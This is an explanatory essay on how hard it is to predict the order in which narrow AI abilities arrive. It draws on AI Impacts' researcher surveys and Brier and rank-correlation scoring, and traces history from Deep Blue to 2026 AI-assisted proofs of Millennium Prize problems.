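# Narrow AI breakthroughs and the unpredictability of their order

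## What counts as a narrow breakthrough, and what it means to predict the order

AI has gained abilities one kind of task at a time, in an order few people foresaw. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 specific goals. The median estimate was under six years for folding laundry and almost 34 years for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates. AI reached the mathematics goal first. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that solved all twelve problems of the 2025 contest. The best human scored 110 points out of 120, according to *LEAP* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving. In October 2026, no robot could yet reliably take a household's laundry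 from the basket to the folded pile, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026).

Predicting the order of breakthroughs helps people who must prepare for AI with limited money and attention. Grace and colleagues give the example of self-driving vehicles, which may replace driving jobs and also call for new infrastructure, changes in the law and protection against hacking. A government that expects them before automated phone banking will spend money differently from one that expects the reverse. Similarly, a laboratory deciding which safeguard to build first has to judge which dangerous abilities will arrive first.

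### Breakthroughs and milestones

A narrow breakthrough is the first time an AI system reaches a stated level on one specialised kind of task. A milestone is a narrow breakthrough worded precisely enough to judge whether it has happened. For example, "AI can fold laundry" is too vague to judge. The 2016 survey specified folding it "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", which a judge could test by having the system fold shirts and timing it.

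The laundry milestone includes speed, while the Putnam milestone requires only performance equal to the best entrants and mentions no time limit. The lack of a time limit helps the case that the Putnam milestone has been met, because the system that Liu and colleagues built needed 34 hours for one of the twelve problems. The system also started from problem statements that another team had already translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A strict judge might decide for that reason that it did not meet the milestone.

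A one-word difference between surveys can change what a milestone requires. Researchers surveyed in 2016 estimated when a robot would assemble any LEGO set using "non-specialized" hardware. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019 that allowed specialised hardware. It lists LEGO among the milestones on which researchers had become more optimistic, but the easier task may explain some of that increase.

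A breakthrough is narrow if its task is narrow, whether the system is specialised or general. Pluribus, which met the survey's poker milestone in 2019, could only play poker. Since about 2020, general models that handle text, code and all kinds of questions have met many milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander reviewed the survey's list using its judges' rulings, by which ChatGPT alone met five new milestones. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) traces the same change in contest mathematics, from AlphaProof, a DeepMind system trained specifically to write formal proofs, to agents that use general-purpose models. One such agent, Liu and colleagues' general coding assistant with mathematical tools attached, matched the best specialised prover on the 2025 problems.

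When one release brings five milestones at once, their order depends mostly on which ones people happened to test first.

### Four dates for one ability

An AI ability usually develops in stages. It becomes feasible, somebody demonstrates it, it becomes reliable, and it comes into wide use. These stages can be years apart.

Feasibility is the most hypothetical of them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in under a year if it chose to, and they tell respondents to ignore whether it would. Zhang and colleagues asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", which is a question about demonstration. Their discussion of Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, illustrates the difference. By 2022 no program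 had beaten the best human players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the milestone may have been feasible all along and that no large laboratory had put in the effort, while the organisers of the Angry Birds contest think that current methods do not suit the game. Nobody can settle this without a serious attempt, so a forecast of feasibility may never be scored.

A system is reliable when it succeeds nearly every time under ordinary conditions. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some tasks are not worth automating below a success rate of 98 per cent. It estimates that evaluators would need about 300 highly varied and almost error-free tasks for every band of task length to measure performance at 99 per cent. A demonstration needs only one success, so it is much easier to date than reliability. Wide use depends on price, law and taste as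 well as on the technology, which is why Grace and colleagues tell their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Which of two abilities came first can depend on which date is used. In April 2010, a team at Berkeley demonstrated a robot that folded towels it had never seen before (Ness, 2010). By date of first demonstration, folding towels came more than fifteen years before Putnam mathematics. But that robot folded only towels and other rectangles, according to IEEE Spectrum, and at first it took 20 minutes over each, according to WGBH (2015). Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports that late in 2026 the folding robots on sale to households still cost thousands of dollars and went to early adopters. Liu and colleagues had released their mathematics system at the start of that year for anyone to run on commercial models. Judged by availability, which is an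 imperfect stand-in for use, mathematics is ahead.

The date that matters depends on the decision. Someone planning for job losses needs to know when a system will be widely used, but someone guarding against cyberattacks needs an earlier date, because a single attacker may do damage with a system that works one time in ten.

### Dates and sequences

A date forecast is a probability distribution over when one milestone is reached, such as 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2030. An order forecast is the probability that one milestone is reached before another, or that a list is reached in a given sequence. The 2016 survey collected date forecasts. Each milestone went to a random subset of respondents, 30 for laundry and 45 for the Putnam. Respondents were not asked which of the two would come first, so readers infer the order from the medians.

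Forecasts of when two milestones will arrive do not determine how likely one is to come first, because that also depends on how the two dates are related. Suppose milestone A is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2029, and milestone B in 2028 or 2030. If the dates are independent, A comes first in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the probability is 75 per cent. If both milestones depend on the same general model, so that they arrive either both early or both late, the only possible pairs are 2027 with 2028 and 2029 with 2030, and A is certain to come first. If they compete for the same engineers, so that one arrives early and the other late, the probability is 50 per cent.

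A forecaster can also be right about the overall pace and wrong about the order, or the reverse. Suppose someone predicts three milestones for 2022, 2024 and 2026, and they arrive in 2026, 2024 and 2022. The average year is right, but the order is backwards. If the predictions are 2030, 2035 and 2040 and the milestones arrive in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the order is right but the last date is off by fourteen years. Surveys of researchers have shown both weaknesses. Alexander judged the 2016 respondents about right on pace, with six milestones arriving earlier than they expected and six later. For the 2022 repeat of the survey, he found that the order researchers expected bore little relation to what happened, with a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

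### Scoring a forecast

Rank correlation measures how well a predicted order matches the actual one, on a scale from -1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. The most common version, due to the psychologist Charles Spearman, takes the difference d between the predicted and actual rank of each item, squares the differences and adds them up. For n items the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

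Of three milestones in the 2016 survey, the median forecasts put laundry first, a high-school history essay second and the Putnam third. In fact the essay came first and the Putnam second, and laundry ranks last because it hasn't been achieved yet. Laundry is off by two places and the others by one each, so the squared differences are 4, 1 and 1. They sum to 6, and the correlation is 1 − 36/24, or −0.5.

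With so few items, the score means little. Three items have only six possible orders, and three of those score 0.5 or better, so a random guess does that well half the time. Longer lists are also hard to score when they include milestones that haven't been reached, because nobody knows yet how to rank those against each other.

Rank correlation also ignores confidence. A forecaster who thought laundry slightly more likely to come first gets the same result as one who was sure of it. The Brier score distinguishes between them. It is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 gave 90 per cent to the essay coming before the Putnam, 60 per cent to laundry coming before the essay and 90 per cent to laundry coming before the Putnam. Only the first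 happened. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81, so most of the penalty comes from the one confident mistake. Their mean is 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by answering 50 per cent to everything.

### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is the uneven performance of one AI system across tasks that look similarly hard to people. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the phrase "jagged intelligence". Gans also cites a field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar.

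Jaggedness shows up in data on the time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. An agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

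Gans offers a simple model of how such a pattern can arise. He places tasks along a line, and the correct answer follows a random walk along it. The AI system has the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them. For a task at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b). This error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, and it can grow larger in wider gaps.

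He compares the result to a bridge with spans of two metres and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but a person crossing spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. Similarly, users who cannot see the gaps in a system's abilities meet its weak regions more often than its average score suggests. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to one metre and four metres, which makes every crossing safer, but the walker still spends 80 per cent of the distance on the longer spans. In the model, scaling up raises performance but leaves its relative unevenness unchanged.

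That last result follows from how Gans represents scaling, as a uniform increase in the density of known points along the line. A laboratory that instead trains heavily on one kind of task fills a gap it has chosen, which changes the shape. Shapes also differ between systems. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) tested 30 model variants on general and scientific idea generation. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.76, but the models did not rank in the same order on both.

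Jaggedness describes a single moment, whereas breakthroughs arrive over years, and the speed of progress determines how long a gap in ability between fields lasts. In January 2026 METR put time horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work. It also reports that horizons in different fields have grown along similar exponential trends. If both double every seven months, the long-run rate in software, visual computer use needs five to seven doublings to reach software's current level, which would take three to four years. If both double every four months, the delay is about two years, although the system is equally jagged. In either case, software would reach each level first as long as the trends stayed parallel, so the order would be easy to predict. It becomes harder to predict when one field speeds up relative to another.

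## What arrived before what, from 1958 to 2026

Forecasters have misjudged which fields would advance faster since AI research began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that one would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it from competing. They had some reason for confidence, because their program had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on logic. Neither prediction had come true by 1968.

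Chess took 39 years. In May 1997 the IBM machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½.

The date of the theorem depends on what counts as important. In October 1996 a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that result counts as important, the theorem came seven months before chess. If an important theorem must answer what most mathematicians would rank as one of the great open questions, it came in 2026, almost three decades after chess. The word "discover" makes the prediction stricter, because people had posed all of these questions.

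Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with the game and ask to talk about poetry. That would mean fluent conversation arriving no later than championship chess, but chess came more than twenty years earlier.

Deep Blue won by searching about 200 million positions a second. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the position at the end of each line with a hand-tuned formula, and chose the move with the best result it could guarantee. This worked because chess has complete rules and only about 35 legal moves in a typical position. People may well use general intelligence to play chess, as Hofstadter supposed, but a machine could play it without general intelligence. The method did not carry over to much else. According to AI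 as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, this older kind of symbolic reasoning works well only in closed domains with fully specified rules and breaks down quickly on real-world problems.

### Vision, Go and protein structure

Early researchers expected vision to be easier than it was. In 1966 Seymour Papert at MIT planned to have students build a significant part of a visual system in one summer, including a program that would name objects. Dependable object recognition took another 46 years. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry.

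AlexNet's designers trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two video-game graphics chips. AI as Normal Technology points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, in the 1980s. They lacked the hardware, and few people thought of using graphics chips for AI until shortly before the breakthrough. Someone in 1988 trying to predict whether chess or vision would come first would have had to foresee what the games industry would build.

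Go seemed too hard for computers for much longer than chess did. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, too many for Deep Blue's kind of search, and nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, perhaps longer. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed it would take ten years. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

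AlphaGo used the type of neural network that had succeeded in vision, and treated the board as a small image. One network learned from human games which moves were worth considering. Another, trained on games that the program played against itself, estimated who was winning. The search could then ignore most of the 250 or so moves available at each turn and stop long before the end of the game. The breakthrough in vision therefore made the one in Go come sooner, a connection that anyone predicting the two dates independently would have missed.

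The same laboratory then turned to proteins, whose function depends on the shape they fold into. In CASP, a contest held since 1994, teams predict structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Entries receive a score out of 100, and about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest class of proteins, the best teams scored about 40 or less in the decade to 2016 and just under 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. It had learned from roughly 170,000 known structures and from comparisons of related proteins across species. There was no famous forecast of when this would happen, so the surprise was the break from the earlier trend.

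### Text and pictures before dependable driving

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. They gave taxi drivers 89 per cent, and writers and illustrators about 4 per cent each. These estimates are for whole occupations, but they imply that driving would be automated well before writing and drawing. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years.

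Progress was faster in generating text and pictures. In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a model that wrote fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. It had learned by predicting the next word in hundreds of billions of words, mostly from the web. By the end of 2022 several systems could produce convincing pictures from a written description, and ChatGPT was available to the public. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 39.4 per cent of American adults aged 18 to 64 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release.

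Driving came first by date of demonstration. In October 2005 a car built at Stanford drove itself along 132 miles of desert track. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, four months after GPT-3. By mid-2025 it served parts of five American cities but was still far from providing most rides anywhere. AI as Normal Technology says that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers, and that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

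The delay between demonstration and use was long because a crash cannot be undone, so a driving system has to be reliable before anyone can use it unsupervised. Programs that write essays did not have to meet that standard before release, since a reader can throw away a bad paragraph. Such reliability is also slow to prove. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe.

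### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Mathematics has moved fastest. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, two DeepMind systems scored 28 of 42 points, which is silver-medal standard. Margondai and colleagues note that experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language and that the systems needed days of computing. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language within the students' time limit and scored 35, a gold-medal result that the organisers certified. The complete set of Putnam solutions from Liu and colleagues followed at the start of 2026.

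FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, uses harder problems, with the hardest in Tier 4. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the Tier 4 set with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. But if Tier 4 had about the same share of errors, they could explain less than half of the rise, even if the early models had solved every faulty problem and received no credit. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that scores on FrontierMath as a whole also rose, from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent in September 2026.

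Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas, but there was hardly any. In May 2026, four months before models finished Tier 4, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model has solved.

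Much more famous problems followed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Another of the seven concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If a fluid starts moving smoothly in three dimensions, does it always stay smooth, or can its speed become infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup? Under the official problem statement, a proof of either answer counts, and a proof of blowup may include an outside force pushing the fluid.

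On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid at rest can blow up under a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents, running on a model not available to the public, found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

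The agents built on a technique developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which stacks infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers so that the combination blows up. In their version, each layer's force was smooth but the combined force was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents appear to have completed the remaining step of keeping the combined force smooth.

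OpenAI turned to the problem because of a rumour that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were also using AI models, had solved a Millennium problem. They had in fact solved several related problems. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that the pair kept in its coding tool, which OpenAI denies. Whoever is right, the date of this breakthrough depended partly on when a company decided to spend millions of dollars on the attempt, and it may have been feasible somewhat earlier.

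Mathematicians were less surprised by which problem was solved than by how it was solved. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. He said this after the solution, but Quanta Magazine's account of the research since 2013 supports him, since it describes a series of results that had brought human mathematicians close.

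The next problem, the Riemann hypothesis, came as a shock. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that the inputs at which a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from one well-understood family. If so, the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their predicted average spacing. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

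Alpöge says he chose the approach and Claude then supplied technical steps that went beyond his knowledge of the subject. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". Within hours of his announcement, a Stanford mathematician released a 900-page draft of a proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Others were still working through it in late November. If the proof is correct, the most famous problem in mathematics was solved with and without AI at almost the same time.

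### How far mathematicians have checked the results

By December 2026 the results had reached different stages of checking. The Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, had received the most scrutiny, at least from computers. Lean checks a proof only against the statement as written, so people must also confirm that the statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof, using several independent checkers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument.

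Other mathematicians repeated the checks on their own machines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A group at Anthropic soon rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, and on 26 November six different checkers accepted the shorter version.

No human yet understands the whole argument. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account and the Clay institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

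OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also has a Lean version, and mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned little from it so far. NPR describes the manuscript as dense and 166 pages long, and James Maynard of Oxford found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. Under the institute's rules, a proof must be in print for two years and generally accepted before it can be considered for a prize.

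Two further claims are less secure. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own Navier–Stokes paper. It argues that a fluid can blow up even without an external force, which is a stronger result than OpenAI's. But Hindustan Times reports that they had not yet released some numerical data that readers need to check a key step. Then in October, OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI counts 706 results, while The Next Web reported 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, so it is still uncertain how many results are correct.

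### Household robots and unfamiliar games

While AI systems were settling questions from the nineteenth century, robots still failed at most housework. They succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, an annual Stanford University report cited by Margondai and colleagues. For comparison, Margondai and colleagues set the human score at 100 per cent because people do such chores routinely. Nobody measured people on the same tasks, but the gap is so wide that the exact human score matters little.

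It is hard to say why housework has lagged, because in every earlier case the explanation came after the breakthrough. "AI as Normal Technology" warns against assuming that the delay will last. Until 2012, researchers cited computer vision as the standard example of something hard for machines.

Unfamiliar puzzles show how quickly such an example can go out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes tests that people can solve without special knowledge and that models cannot pass by recalling what they have read. On the 2025 version, ARC-AGI-2, people succeeded in 62 per cent of 13,405 attempts, typically in about two minutes, while leading AI systems scored under 5 per cent. Margondai and colleagues cited this result as evidence of a lasting human advantage in dealing with novelty, but added that such advantages were shrinking.

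The next version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve every game. The foundation reported that the best AI score at release was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. That harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context over a long session. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare Astra with other models. The 37-point gap suggests that the lower score was partly due to a lack of suitable software around the model, rather than a lack of ability.

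The table lists the main cases in order of date.

| Ability | Date demonstrated | Method that unlocked it | What had been expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | May 1997 | Fast search with a hand-tuned scoring formula | By 1968 (Simon and Newell); only with general intelligence (Hofstadter) |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2012 | Deep learning on graphics chips | A large part of the work done in one summer, 1966 |
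| Beating a top Go player | March 2016 | Neural networks guiding a search | A century or more (Hut, 1997); about 2024 (Coulom) |
| Writing fluent text | June 2020 | Predicting the next word across much of the web | After driving (implied by Frey and Osborne) |
| Driverless taxis open to the public, in one area | October 2020 | Sensors, detailed maps and neural networks, with years of road testing | Most Lyft rides by 2021 (Zimmer) |
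| Predicting protein structure | November 2020 | Neural network trained on known structures | No well-known date |
| Making pictures from a description | 2022 | Neural networks trained on captioned images | After driving (implied by Frey and Osborne) |
| Olympiad gold and full marks on the Putnam | July 2025 and early 2026 | Language models trained to reason; Lean for the Putnam | About 2050 for the Putnam (2016 survey) |
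| Proving a Navier–Stokes blowup, with an outside force | September 2026 | Thousands of agents extending a human technique | Next of the Millennium problems (Hairer, afterwards) |
| Learning unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | September 2026, at 62.7 per cent | General language model with a suitable harness | No well-known date |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician | November 2026 | Language model, with Lean as checker | About 2050 (Tao) |
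| Doing most household tasks | Not yet | Unknown | Laundry by about 2022 (2016 survey) |

### Cases picked in hindsight

This table makes experts look wrong more often than they are, because people retell the stories with surprising outcomes and tend to forget forecasts that came true. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in chess programs' ratings and correctly predicted that a machine would beat the best human player by 2000. His forecast is much less well known than Hofstadter's mistaken one.

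AI as Normal Technology observes that researchers pay attention to tasks on which people and machines differ, so the table also leaves out tasks that are easy or hard for both. Programmers automate thousands of the easy ones, such as measuring how bright an image is, but nobody records them as breakthroughs. The hard ones, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, attract little serious work. Most people would have predicted that computers would measure brightness before they read undeciphered scripts, and so far they would have been right. If the table included all such pairs, the order of progress would look far more predictable.

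The cases are also not fully independent, because almost every advance listed after chess relied on deep learning. A forecaster who missed its importance in 2010 would have been wrong about Go, proteins, text and pictures together. Counting that as four separate failures exaggerates how often forecasters go wrong.

The technical reasons also deserve some suspicion, because people worked them out after they knew the result. If driverless taxis had filled every city by 2018 and fluent text had not arrived until 2035, commentators would have explained that roads have written rules and cameras supply endless data, whereas language requires common sense. That explanation sounds as good as the one people give for the actual order. To find out how often expectations about order fail, someone has to list tasks in advance, record what people expect for each, and then count every result, including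 the correct predictions.

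## What surveys of AI researchers predicted, and what came first

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time asking when AI would be able to do each task on a list. The first list had 32 tasks, from winning at poker to writing a bestselling novel. Because Grace's team chose the tasks in advance, the results include correct forecasts as well as memorable mistakes.

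Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged that respondents had some idea which areas of AI would progress fastest, while Alexander, who scored the 2022 forecasts, found that respondents had almost none. Much of this apparent conflict disappears if both surveys are scored in the same way, because the link between expected and actual order is then weak in both.

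### Who answered

For the first two surveys, Grace's team wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2016, 352 replied, or 21 per cent. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 and received 738 responses, some of them partial. Only about 6 per cent of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so a change in the median between the two years may reflect differences in who responded as well as changes in opinion.

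The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two and, according to AI Impacts, had 2,778 participants. For the latest survey, in December 2024, the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. The team received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

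| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Machines better than people at every task (50% chance) | Every occupation automatable (50% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

With response rates this low, the people who answered may differ from those who did not. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that critics underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. In 2023 her team compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. But the team could compare only traits it could observe, so it could not tell whether, for example, people with strong opinions about AI had replied more often than their colleagues.

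*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises a different worry, that AI researchers as a group may be too optimistic about their own field. If they are, the bias has not been strong enough to make their recent forecasts too early. A bias that brought every predicted date forward by the same proportion would also have little effect on the predicted order.

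Portfolio reports that Grace's team thinks the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. This is a more serious gap for predicting order, because these researchers can see unreleased models and so are the most likely to know which abilities are about to arrive.

### How the wording changed the answers

Each respondent received the milestone questions in one of two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, people gave the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years form, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two forms often produced inconsistent answers. In 2016, respondents given the fixed-probabilities form estimated a median of 10 years until AI had an even chance of composing a Top 40 song, but those given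 the fixed-years form put the chance of this within 10 years at a median of 27.5 per cent.

The form of the question affected the order in which respondents seemed to expect milestones, as well as how soon. Levermore checked ten milestones and found that five came later in the fixed-years form than in the fixed-probabilities form, three stayed the same and two came earlier. The Top 40 song and a song indistinguishable from one by Taylor Swift both had a median of ten years in the fixed-probabilities form, but in the fixed-years form the Top 40 song came later and the Taylor Swift song came earlier.

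The last two columns of the table above show a larger inconsistency. AI Impacts asked some people when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others, after a list of specific jobs, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yet the 2024 respondents expected machines to reach the task milestone 56 years before the occupation milestone. Portfolio says the survey team is unsure why the gap is so large and thinks differences in definition and framing may contribute.

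Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no respondent held this contradictory view. Different people also answered about different milestones, so ranking the milestones by their medians combines the answers of groups that never compared the tasks with one another.

Median dates also depend on analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst has to fit a curve through each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. A small difference between two published medians may therefore come more from the analysis than from the tasks.

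Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar population in 2019, between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but they reworded many questions. Their definition of human-level AI, for example, covers almost all economically relevant tasks rather than every task. AI Impacts concludes that much of their data is not directly comparable with its own, especially given how much framing affects answers.

### Levermore's score for the 2016 forecasts

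Levermore took the median forecasts in the fixed-probabilities form and judged in February 2023 which milestones AI had reached. Six and a half years had passed since the survey, but a laboratory may need up to a year to implement a feasible task, so he scored the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey.

He counted 10 milestones as reached and 22 as not. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for giving every milestone a 50 per cent chance.

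He then tested whether forecasts of slower or faster progress would have scored better. Multiplying every forecast delay by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing every delay by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. The 2016 respondents therefore had the speed of progress about right over those six years.

To test how well the respondents had predicted the order of the milestones, Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts, so that folding laundry might get the dates for the Putnam competition. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the real ones. He took this as slight evidence that the respondents knew which areas would progress fastest.

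That comparison depends on a single shuffle, which may have been lucky or unlucky. The average over every possible shuffle is a fairer benchmark. Levermore did not calculate it, but it can be calculated from his table. The arithmetic and conclusions in the next part are new.

### The forecasts against all possible shuffles

Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the respondents had given, and counted anything below 10 per cent as 10 per cent. The 32 forecasts therefore take only three values. Of the 24 milestones counted as 10 per cent, 6 happened. Of the 7 at 50 per cent, 3 happened, and the one at 90 per cent happened too.

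A forecast of 10 per cent adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the total if the event happens and 0.1² = 0.01 if it does not, so the first group adds 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04. A forecast of 50 per cent adds 0.25 either way, so the second group adds 7 × 0.25 = 1.75. The single forecast of 90 per cent adds 0.01. The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.2125, which matches Levermore's score.

Suppose someone assigns the same 32 forecasts to the milestones at random. Ten of the 32 milestones happened, so each forecast has a 0.3125 chance of being matched with one that happened. The average squared error of a 10 per cent forecast becomes 0.3125 × 0.81 + 0.6875 × 0.01 = 0.26. For a 50 per cent forecast it is still 0.25, and for a 90 per cent forecast it rises to 0.56.

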